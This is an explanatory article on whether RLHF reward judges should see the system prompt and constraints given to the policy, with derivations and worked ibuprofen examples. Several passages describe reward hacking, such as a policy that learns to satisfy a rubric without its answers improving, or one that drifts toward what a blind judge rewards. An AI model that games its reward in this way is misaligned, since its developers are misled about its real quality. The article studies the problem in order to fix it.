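# Should reward judges see the instructions and conditions the policy was given?

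## What a reward judge is shown

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After a model has learned to continue ordinary text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward judge scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The reward judge can be another neural network, a prompted language model or an ordinary program.

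The policy receives a request and often conditions such as a length limit, a tone, or a company's rules about what to leave out. Developers have to decide how much of this to show the judge. Practice ranges from showing it everything the policy received to showing it only the response.

### How a score changes a model

The RLHF Book, researcher Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes the basic training loop. Developers collect prompts typical of the tasks the model should do well. The policy writes a batch of responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens in the higher-scoring responses more likely.

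*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes one version of the update in detail. The policy writes eight responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. If two responses earn 1 and six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the two have an advantage of +0.75 and the six have −0.25. The update then makes the tokens in the two higher-scoring responses more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely. If all eight earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the software discards the group. The policy learns only from differences between scores, so it matters a great deal what the judge can tell apart.

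Many recipes also hold the policy near its starting point. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, writes the goal of training as maximising

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward and π the policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning. In the second term, the KL penalty, D_KL measures how much the policy's distribution of responses differs from the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The Olmo 3 team dropped this term and reported that doing so caused no instability.

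A score can also be used without training the model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, includes methods in which the model revises its answer using a judge's feedback, with its parameters unchanged.

### Reward models, LLM judges and verifiers

A reward model is a network that has learned from human preferences or ratings to give a response a number. The standard training method, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets it out, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each item in a comparison has a hidden strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, turns this into

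P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 2 points between the scores therefore means an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. To train the network, developers show it a prompt x with a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r, and minimise the loss −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). The loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the gap.

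The x in that formula is whatever text the developers put there, and leaving something out can teach the reward model the wrong lesson. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Developers can make a training pair by prompting a model once with the constraint and once without it, then labelling the poem that follows the constraint as the chosen one. Lambert stresses that the prompt stored with the pair has to include the constraint. Otherwise, the label would teach the reward model that people prefer sentences starting with g even when they haven't asked for them.

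An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to evaluate responses. It needs no special training, and it can score a response, pick the better of two or write a critique. The idea spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

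Verifiers are programs that check a rule without a language model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes two benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, that use them to check length, required keywords and output format. *Olmo 3* used the same kind of check in training. A set of functions tested up to five constraints from the prompt, and the response earned 1 if it satisfied all of them and 0 otherwise. Flattery can't change the result of a word count, but the count also doesn't measure what the text is about.

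### What the policy reads and what the judge reads

A policy's input may begin with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer places before the conversation and that the user often never sees. The user's request follows, perhaps with constraints and with documents that a search system has retrieved. In a longer conversation, the input also includes all the earlier turns, and as Lambert explains, the software packs everything into one sequence of tokens. In Lambert's example, the system prompt asks for the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A judge that receives only the user's question can't tell that the pirate style was requested. Some training runs also add instructions that the finished model will never get in use, such as an inoculation prompt, which permits an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model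 does not learn it as a general habit.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, write that standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt or the policy document that the scored model was meant to follow. This is true of the best-known templates. The MT-Bench prompt, which Lambert reprints, has slots for the user's question and two answers. The Arena-Hard-Auto prompt, which appears in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), also presents a user prompt and two answers, and it tells the judge to write its own answer first. If there was a system prompt, the judge writes its answer without seeing that prompt, then grades the other two with its own answer in its context.

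Training software can give the judge even less. A sample grader in OpenAI's documentation receives a reference answer and the model's answer, but not the request. (OpenAI is deprecating graders in its evaluation and fine-tuning products.) In verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, the basic reward function takes the name of the data source, the response, the correct answer and a field for extra information. The prompt is not a separate argument, though a developer could put it in the extra field. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* guide describes templates with placeholders that the developer can fill from the model's output or from any field in the training data.

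So when a judge is blind, it is usually because nobody changed a default. The question slot in MT-Bench could also hold a system prompt. The judge prompt in *Olmo 3* is a counterexample to the claim by Kumar and colleagues. It includes the conversation history and an instruction to make sure the answer gives priority to any system prompt.

Sometimes the judge sees information that the policy did not, such as a reference answer or a rubric. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a weighted list of criteria for each prompt before training began. The judge scored responses against this list, but the policy saw only the prompt.

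That leaves five designs to compare. The first two are both blind judges.

| Design | What the judge gets besides the response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Response-only | Nothing | The blind judge that Kumar and colleagues used for instruction following |
| Request-only | The request | MT-Bench's template, where the policy also had a system prompt |
| Constraint-only checker | The constraints | The instruction-following functions in *Olmo 3* |
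| Informed | The request and the stated conditions | The chat judge in *Olmo 3* |
| Hidden specification | A rubric or reference answer that the policy never saw | The rubric judge of Weng and colleagues |

### One medicine, five judges

Suppose a user asks a health assistant to explain what ibuprofen is for. The system prompt demands an answer of under 60 words, with no brand names, at a reading age of ten. Now take five bad answers, each with a single fault:

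- One runs to 140 words.
- One calls the medicine Nurofen.
- One explains that it "inhibits prostaglandin synthesis".
- One describes paracetamol instead, briefly and simply.
- One claims that ibuprofen kills germs.

A judge that sees only the response can catch the error about germs if it knows some medicine. The paracetamol answer looks fine to it because nothing in the answer shows that the user asked about something else. The other three also look fine, and the judge may even rank the 140-word answer highest. The MT-Bench instructions, for example, tell the judge to consider depth and level of detail, though they also tell it to ignore length.

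A judge that sees the request as well as the answer can catch the problem with the paracetamol answer, but it still can't check the word limit, the brand name or the reading age. It can also mark an answer down as thin or childish when the policy was following the system prompt.

The constraint-only checker has the opposite pattern. A program counts the words and searches for brand names, though it will miss any brand that its author forgot to list. Reading age is harder to reduce to a rule. For a similar set of constraints, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to check formatting and vocabulary and an LLM judge to check meaning, one constraint at a time. The LLM judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.82 and 0.83. With all three checks in place, the long answer fails, as do the answers with the brand name and the prostaglandins. The answers with paracetamol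 and the germs pass, and so would "Drink some water when you are hot."

An informed judge has what it needs to catch all five. Whether it does so is another matter, because language models are not dependable at strict constraints when they give one overall score. One remedy is to ask narrower questions. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the judge receives the instruction, the response and a single checklist question, and answers yes or no. Another is to hand the counting to a program, as Weng and colleagues do. They combine a rubric score s_r, the pass rate of the programs s_c, and an overall score s_g from a language model, each between 0 and 1:

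R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

Suppose α is 1, the rubric score is 0.9 and the overall score is 0.8, and that one program checks length and another checks brand names. An answer that passes both programs earns 0.90. If it is too long, the pass rate drops to a half and the reward to 0.73. On the part of the RewardBench v2 benchmark that tests precise instructions, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 34.4 as a plain judge and 53.8 with the combined method. GPT-5, a different model, wrote the rubrics, so the programs may account for only part of the gain.

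A judge with a hidden specification can catch faults that nobody told the policy to avoid. A rubric might ask whether the answer warns people with stomach ulcers, and an answer without the warning would lose points even if it met every condition in the system prompt. But unless the judge also has the system prompt, it can catch the five faults above only if the rubric covers them. If the rubric leaves out brand names, an answer that names Nurofen passes. Rubric scores can also be misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Using a stronger judge in training did not remove this disagreement. The policy had evidently learned to satisfy the rubric, but it is much less clear that its answers had improved.

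### Why anyone would hide the conditions

The argument for showing the judge the conditions is that some errors exist only in relation to text outside the response. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a homeowner asked what it typically costs to build a second storey. The assistant looked up three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply checked it three times and found nothing wrong, understandably, since it reads like sensible caution. The same judge flagged the reply when it could also see the passages, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

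Using a better judge does not make up for missing context. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive costing at least ten times as much as the cheapest, on claims that people had checked against source documents. Without the documents, the best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while even the worst reached 0.775 with them. The study withheld documents rather than system prompts, but the same reasoning applies to both. If an answer is right under one system prompt and wrong under another, a judge shown neither prompt must give it the same score in both cases, apart from noise.

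The argument for hiding the conditions is that anything a judge reads can mislead it. In the same experiments, a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, showing a correct reference summary with the source article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. These results are a good reason to choose carefully what goes into a judge's prompt. They are weaker evidence against showing it the policy's instructions, because the policy didn't have to follow the wrong document or the reference summary.

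Text written to sway the judge is more worrying. Lambert mentions a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether people who write prompts should also rate the answers, since they may reward agreement with their own views. An LLM judge that reads the whole conversation faces a similar risk. The user may have written "my pharmacist says ibuprofen kills germs", and the policy may have agreed in earlier turns. A judge that sees only the response can mark the claim as false without being exposed to that influence, while a judge that sees the conversation has to disregard it. Better models may do so more often, but even a better model can't know that the limit was 60 words if it isn't shown the instructions.

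## What a policy learns from a judge that cannot see its conditions

A judge that cannot see the policy's word limit still has to score the answer, and the policy learns from that score. We can work out what the policy learns with a little algebra.

### The best score a blind judge can give

Write x for the request, c for the stated conditions and y for the response. Let r(x, c, y) be the true reward, meaning the score that the response deserves given both the request and the conditions. A request-only judge has to give each pair (x, y) a single number s, whatever c was. If errors cost the square of their size, its expected error is

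E[(s − r)²] = s² − 2s·E[r] + E[r²]

The derivative with respect to s is 2s − 2E[r], which is zero when s equals E[r]. So the judge's best score is the average of the true reward over the conditions that occur with that request:

R(x, y) = Σ_c P(c | x) · r(x, c, y)

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for any model that learns scores by least squares from ratings whose context is missing.

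Suppose many users ask a health assistant what ibuprofen is for. The system prompt asks for a long answer in 70% of cases and a short one in 30%. An answer earns 1 if it has the right length and 0 if it doesn't. The best judge that can't see the system prompt gives each answer its average reward, which is 0.7 for a long answer and 0.3 for a short one. It is generous to assume that an LLM judge does this well, because it hasn't been fitted to data from these users. Its scores depend on what it assumes people usually want.

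The scores 0.7 and 0.3 are correct as averages. If the policy couldn't see the conditions either, they would be the right scores to train on, because the policy would have to treat all these users alike and a long answer would suit 70% of them. The problem arises because the policy can tell the two groups of users apart and the judge can't.

### What training does with that score

Lambert's formula for the goal of training, reward minus a KL penalty, applies here with R as the reward. For one request under one set of conditions, training maximises

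Σ_y π(y)·R(x, y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·log(π(y) / π_ref(y | x, c))

The probabilities π(y) have to add up to 1. To handle that constraint, add a Lagrange multiplier λ, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(x, y) − β·(log(π(y) / π_ref(y | x, c)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y | x, c) + R(x, y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the best policy:

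π*(y | x, c) = π_ref(y | x, c) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x, c)

Z(x, c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the same result differently, by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The result is older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its exponential form to statistical physics and control theory.

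The conditions c appear on the right-hand side only in π_ref and in Z, and Z cancels when you compare two responses to the same prompt:

π*(y₁ | x, c) / π*(y₂ | x, c) = [π_ref(y₁ | x, c) / π_ref(y₂ | x, c)] · exp((R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that, with a blind judge, is the same under every set of conditions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. In this view, a blind judge supplies the same evidence for long answers whether the user asked for a long or a short one.

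A policy that already follows its conditions will keep doing so only where its original tendency to follow them outweighs the judge's reward for other responses. If the reference policy ignores a condition, giving each response the same probability with and without it, the best policy under a blind judge ignores it too, so no amount of this training will teach the policy to follow it.

### Long and short answers

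Suppose the reference policy writes an answer of the requested length 80% of the time, so a user who asks for a short answer has 4 to 1 odds of getting one. The blind judge scores short answers 0.4 lower than long ones. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by e^(−0.4), or 0.67, which lowers them to about 2.7 to 1, so 73% of these users get a short answer. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^(−4), or 0.018, and 7% get one. An informed judge scores the short answer 1 and the long one 0, which raises the share to 92% at β = 1 and nearly 100% at β = 0.1.

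The same calculation works for the users who ask for long answers:

| β | Informed judge: right length | Blind judge: short when asked for short | Blind judge: long when asked for long | Blind judge: right length, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 92% | 73% | 86% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 64% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 7% | 99.5% | 72% |
| 0.04 | over 99.9% | 0.02% | over 99.9% | 70% |

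With a strong KL penalty, hiding the conditions from the judge does little harm overall, and average performance even rises slightly because the majority gains more than the minority loses. With a weak penalty, the policy ends up worse than it was before training. The developer might not notice, because at β = 0.1 the blind judge's average score rises from 0.55 to 0.69 while the share of users who get the length they asked for falls from 80% to 72%.

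Most training uses the weaker penalties. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) treats β = 1 as a stress test and gives 0.04 as an example of a common value in training with verifiers. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used 0.1 for almost all of its applications and 0.01 for one. These values can't be compared directly across projects, because the effect of β depends on its size relative to the gaps between scores. If every score were ten times larger, β = 1 would have the effect that 0.1 has here.

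Some recipes, such as *Olmo 3*'s, have no KL penalty. Suppose such a recipe draws eight responses to a prompt that asks for a short answer, and six are short and two are long. A blind judge gives the short answers 0.3 each and the long ones 0.7 each. The average is 0.4, so the short answers have an advantage of −0.1 and the long ones +0.3, and the update makes long answers more likely even though the user asked for a short one. If all eight are short, which happens about 17% of the time at the start, their scores are equal and the software discards the group. Those groups therefore do nothing to offset the push towards long answers, and training eventually removes the policy's initial habit of answering briefly when asked.

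The formula also describes an ideal optimum, and real training can lose more than the formula predicts. The experiments in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used tiny policies that chose each token based only on the previous one. With β at 0.02, 99.6% of the outputs were valid, but their variety had collapsed. The same thing happened with all eight starting models.

### When the response hints at the conditions

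The scores of 0.7 and 0.3 rest on the assumption that the responses in the judge's training data were independent of the conditions. That would be true if developers had paired them at random. But if the responses came from a policy that could read the system prompt, a short answer is a sign that somebody asked for one.

With the reference policy above, 62% of answers are long, and 90% of those went to people who wanted a long answer. Of the short answers, 63% went to people who wanted a short one. A blind judge that learned from ratings of these answers would score long answers 0.90 and short ones 0.63. This narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.27, so users who ask for short answers get them 75% of the time at β = 1 and 21% of the time at β = 0.1. The 21% is better than 7% but still far below the 80% before training. The scores also go out of date as the policy changes. By the end of the β = 0.1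 run, nearly everyone would get long answers, and only about 74% of those answers would go to people who wanted them, but the judge would still score them 0.90.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as confounding, in which an unseen cause affects both the text that people rate and the rating they give it. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model trained without information about who asked may learn to score answers higher for using jargon.

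### A reward that only looked for five words

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The reward was the fraction of these five ingredients that did not appear in the response, regardless of whether the model was choosing its own ingredients or describing somebody else's. Training used a KL penalty with β = 0.04.

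The model left out all five in 4% of its own ingredient lists before training and 92% after. Agarwal also asked the model what a professional chef would typically put in the traditional dish. The share of answers that correctly included at least one of the five fell from 93% to 14%, so the model had learned to avoid the words even where they were the right answer.

This fits the algebra, but a blind reward can't be the whole explanation. When Agarwal trained the model without any reward, by imitation on recipes with the five ingredients replaced, the share for the chef question also fell, to 36%. Some of the damage probably comes from a habit learned on one kind of request spreading to others.

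Agarwal then tried a reward that did depend on the question. It rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients when asked what it would use, and for including them when asked what a chef would use. The prompts made the difference plain, so this should in principle have fixed the problem, but the two rewards conflicted throughout training. The policy ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere, and left out all five in only 3% of its own lists. Agarwal's explanation is that a small add-on to the network's weights did not learn to tell the two questions apart. Two runs on one small model are weak evidence, but they suggest that a policy may not find the right behaviour even when an informed reward makes it optimal.

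### Hidden context and the Borda count

So far we have assumed that the judge learns from ratings. Most reward models learn from comparisons instead, and one that does so without seeing the conditions doesn't even recover the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's preferences but does not reach the reward model. This includes a missing system prompt and the identity of the person who chose between the two responses.

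They prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating a response drawn at random from the same set of n candidates:

BC(y) = (1/n) · Σ_z P(y preferred to z)

The probability P mixes together all the hidden conditions, and a response counts as beating itself half the time.

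Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score it likes. For one pair of responses, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to r(y) is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z). At the minimum, these derivatives must average to zero over all the candidates z, so

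(1/n) · Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = BC(y)

The left-hand side always rises with r(y), and it is the same function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and vice versa.

To see how this can differ from the average, change the ibuprofen example a little. The 70% who asked for a long answer prefer it only mildly, so for them a long answer is worth 1 and a short one 0.8. The other 30% need text that fits on a label. For them a short answer is worth 1 and a long one nothing. The averages are then:

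- long: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70
- short: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86

A judge trained on ratings would prefer the short answer. But the long answer wins 70% of comparisons. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6, and the short answer's is 0.4. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore prefers the long one. A comparison records which answer was better but not by how much, so people for whom a long answer is useless count no more than people who would hardly mind a short one.

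With two candidates, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, it can also differ from the majority, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with three options. Option A is worth 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. Option B is worth 3 in 90% of cases and 1 in the rest, and option C is always worth 2. A has the highest average, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and it beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises B's Borda count to 0.60, just above A's 0.57. Without C, A would win. So the reward model's preference between two responses can depend on which other responses the developers collected.

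A better algorithm can't solve this in general. Suppose response A is always worth 0, and response B is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half. Each response wins half the comparisons, but B has the better average. If B were instead worth 1 half the time and −3 the other half, each would still win half the comparisons, but A would have the better average. The comparison data are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the missing context or a measure of how strongly people felt.

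The size of the gap between scores also changes. In the original example, where only the right length earned anything, the long answer wins 70% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry training turns that into a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than twice the gap between the averages. Users who ask for short answers would then get them 63% of the time at β = 1 and less than 0.1% of the time at β = 0.1.

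Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model was not shown which instruction applied. This hardly mattered at first, because the prompts differed so much between the two groups that the model could infer the instruction from them. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction.

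They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. The reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for the one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for the one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so it isn't a solution on its own.

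Their remedy is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting people's preferences. When they scored each response by the bottom of its range, the best version preferred the harmful response in 13% of pairs, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This is useful when nobody recorded the context, but it makes the judge cautious and does not identify which instruction applied. A developer who still has the system prompt can include it in the judge's input.

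### When a judge can safely ignore a condition

None of this means that a judge needs every word of the system prompt. Kumar and colleagues give a test for what can go, adapted from work on control systems by W. Ross Ashby and Roger Conant. Let h(c) be the part of the conditions that reaches the judge, and let a(y, c) be the verdict that response y deserves under conditions c. What the judge sees is adequate if

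h(c) = h(c′) implies a(y, c) = a(y, c′) for every response y

A judge that cannot tell two sets of conditions apart can always be correct only if every response deserves the same verdict under both. Otherwise, it must misjudge at least one response under one of them.

"Think the question through before you answer" passes this test if the judge scores only the final answer, because removing that line from the system prompt doesn't change how good a given final answer is. "Answer in under 60 words" fails because a sound answer of 140 words is acceptable only without that line.

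The test is strict because it covers "every response", including rare ones. An error that is rare before training can become common if the judge rewards it. Suppose the reference policy breaks the rule against brand names by writing "Nurofen" in 1% of its answers about ibuprofen, and the blind judge scores those answers 0.3 higher because they seem more specific. At β = 0.1, training raises that 1% to 17%. The judge may therefore need the rule even though most answers follow it before training. Kumar and colleagues measured harm of this kind in systems that revised their answers on a blind judge's advice.

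The judge may not need to see a condition separately if the request reveals it, as the prompts in HH-RLHF did at first. A condition that raises or lowers every response's score by the same amount also doesn't affect training, because only the differences between scores matter, though it could still change a pass into a fail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar doubt that many conditions have such a uniform effect. They point out that the best length for a summary is not the best length for a story, so a change of task can reverse which of two responses is better.

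A developer can use the test to find where a blind judge must go wrong, but not how often. Finding how often requires measurement, and most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues drew from the theory failed. The test is still a practical way to shorten a judge's prompt. For each line of the system prompt, the developer can try to think of a response that would be acceptable without the line but not with it, or the reverse, and must keep the line if there is one.

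## Whether reward models use the prompt they are given

Including a line of the system prompt in a judge's input helps only if that line affects the score. A reward model can receive the whole prompt, including the conditions, and still base its score mostly on the response.

The training loss allows a reward model to ignore the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different examples in a preference dataset usually contain different pairs of responses. The loss falls whenever the model widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and the model can often do that by learning what chosen responses tend to look like. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the example in *RRM* of a dataset in which the chosen response is the longer one 80% of the time. A model that always preferred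 the longer response would be right on 80% of those pairs without using the prompts.

Mao and colleagues tested whether an open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, uses its prompt. They took pairs of responses from two datasets the model had trained on and replaced each pair's prompt with other prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values. But if the user asked about tax and both responses are about ibuprofen, their scores should be close. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since the claim that ibuprofen kills germs is false whatever the user asked, whereas a gap that comes from a preference for length or bullet points is not legitimate.

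### The constant that pairwise training leaves open

Scores for different prompts are not necessarily on the same scale, which complicates any attempt to measure the prompt's effect. Take a reward model r and add a number c(x) that can differ from prompt to prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the per-prompt offset c(x) cancels and the loss does not determine it. For two answers to the same question about ibuprofen, scores of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 9 and 8.

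The offset does no harm in the training described so far, because that training also compares only responses to the same prompt. But it matters if a developer keeps every response that scores above some threshold, or the top 30% of responses pooled across many prompts.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the size of these offsets. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings of helpfulness, the average rating hardly differed from prompt to prompt. Yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the scores of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

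The offsets do carry some information about helpfulness. On the older HelpSteer data, where human ratings do differ between prompts, the researchers kept the top 30% of responses by score. They then subtracted from each score the model's average for that prompt, estimated from separately generated responses, and selected again. The helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It fell most for a model trained only on pairwise preferences, so a network can learn something useful about c(x) even though the loss does not require it.

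Training on ratings rather than pairs does fix the offset, because the loss then penalizes any error in a prompt's average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without this penalty. At 1.7 billion parameters, including it raised the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.118 points, but accuracy on pairs from the same prompt fell from 76.1% to 75.3%. The model trained without the penalty would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark that compares responses only within a prompt.

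### Splitting a score into two parts

Mao and colleagues write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The prompt-free reward, r₂, depends only on the response. The prompt-related reward, r₁, is the remainder, and it can change with the prompt.

Averaging a response's score over many prompts can give a badly misleading estimate of r₂. Pairwise training allows scores under different prompts to have different scales, so one prompt can dominate the average. In the paper's example, response y₁ scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while y₂ scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The averages are 1,000 for y₁ and 0.999 for y₂, even though y₂ scores higher on 99.9% of prompts.

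So Mao and colleagues average preferences instead, which always lie between 0 and 1. Write Δr(x) for the gap between the scores of two responses under prompt x. Their prompt-free gap is the number Δr₂ that satisfies

E_x[σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂)] = 1/2

After Δr₂ is removed, the model's remaining preference favours neither response on average over the prompts. In the example above, Δr₂ is about −0.998, which correctly favours y₂. The left-hand side always falls as Δr₂ rises, so binary search can find the value that makes the average one half, without a second reward model. The equation comes from an information-theoretic condition that the prompt-related preference should share no information with the overall preference between the two responses and should otherwise carry as much information as possible.

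Suppose a reward model scores a long answer about ibuprofen 3 points higher than a short one when the user asks for detail, and 1 point higher when the user asks for brevity. If the two prompts are equally likely, Δr₂ is 2, because the remaining prompt-related gaps are +1 for the first user and −1 for the second, and σ(1) and σ(−1) average to one half. The request for brevity does affect the scores, but the model's general bias toward long answers is larger than that effect, so it still ranks the long answer first.

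The average should give more weight to prompts that were likely to produce these two responses. Developers who have the model that wrote the responses can calculate how likely each prompt was to produce them. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. At p = 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, so for most public datasets the size of the prompt-free part depends on a number the researchers choose. The split also assumes that the two parts add up, which may not be true of a real network. For that reason, Mao and colleagues use Δr₂ only to decide which pairs to train on, and do not use r₁ as a score.

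### Choosing pairs that work against the habit

The method computes Δr₂ for each pair during training, as the chosen response's prompt-free reward minus the rejected one's. If Δr₂ is below a moving threshold, the model trains on the pair. Otherwise the pair returns to the pool and can be reconsidered a limited number of times. When Δr₂ is large, the model already scores the chosen response higher for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so training on the pair could strengthen that bias. Training on a pair with a negative Δr₂ helps to correct the bias, because the prompt-free reward is higher for the rejected response.

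Mao and colleagues first tried this on pairs from SHP, a collection of human preferences between Reddit comments. To create a length bias, they arranged for the chosen response to be longer in 80% of the pairs. With ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter model soon developed a large preference for length that did not depend on the prompt, and it scored 50.6% on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known answers. Selecting pairs raised the score to 55.8%.

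A second dataset tests stated conditions more directly. For half of the SHP pairs, the researchers added a copy with the labels reversed and a sentence in the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the reversed label correct. A model that used this sentence could have learned from both versions. Ordinary training instead produced a preference, independent of the prompt, for the responses that people had originally rejected. Accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the added pairs. Selecting pairs raised accuracy to 51.6%.

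This is good evidence that putting a condition in the prompt does not make a reward model use it. It is weaker evidence that the remedy works, because the method gave priority to the original pairs and RewardBench doesn't test whether the model would have followed the sentences about length.

The selection method also did well on ordinary data. Mao and colleagues trained reward models on 300,000 pairs from a public mixture. With Llama 3 8B as the base, standard training reached 72% accuracy on RewardBench and their method reached 82%. The method of Liu and colleagues, which adds new pairs instead of selecting among the old ones, reached 77%.

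### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues divide the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and the responses, and an artifact, which depends on the responses alone. If the two always occur together, it is impossible to tell from any amount of ordinary preference data which one people cared about. They therefore create pairs in which one occurs without the other.

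Suppose the prompt asks about ibuprofen and comes with a chosen and a rejected response. The method borrows two pairs of responses from other prompts, say about sourdough and tax. There are now six responses and 15 possible pairs, including the original one. The other 14 receive labels by rule:

- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other does not. The one that belongs wins, even if it is the response that people rejected.
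- In six pairs, both responses come from elsewhere, and the label is a tie.

The new pairs make length a weaker predictor of the label. In the earlier dataset, the chosen response is longer 80% of the time. In the eight new pairs with a winner, both the winner and the loser are a mixture of chosen and rejected responses, so the longer one wins only about half the time. Across all nine pairs with a winner, length alone predicts the label (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9 = 53% of the time. The model therefore gains much less from favoring longer responses, but Liu and colleagues' claim that their pairs remove the artifact's influence entirely seems too strong, since the original pairs are still in the data.

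They trained a model on 700,000 original pairs, then took a random half of the new pairs and kept only those on which that model was clearly wrong. Retraining on the resulting 2.4 million pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The fall may not be inherent to the method, because reasoning accuracy improved when Mao and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B.

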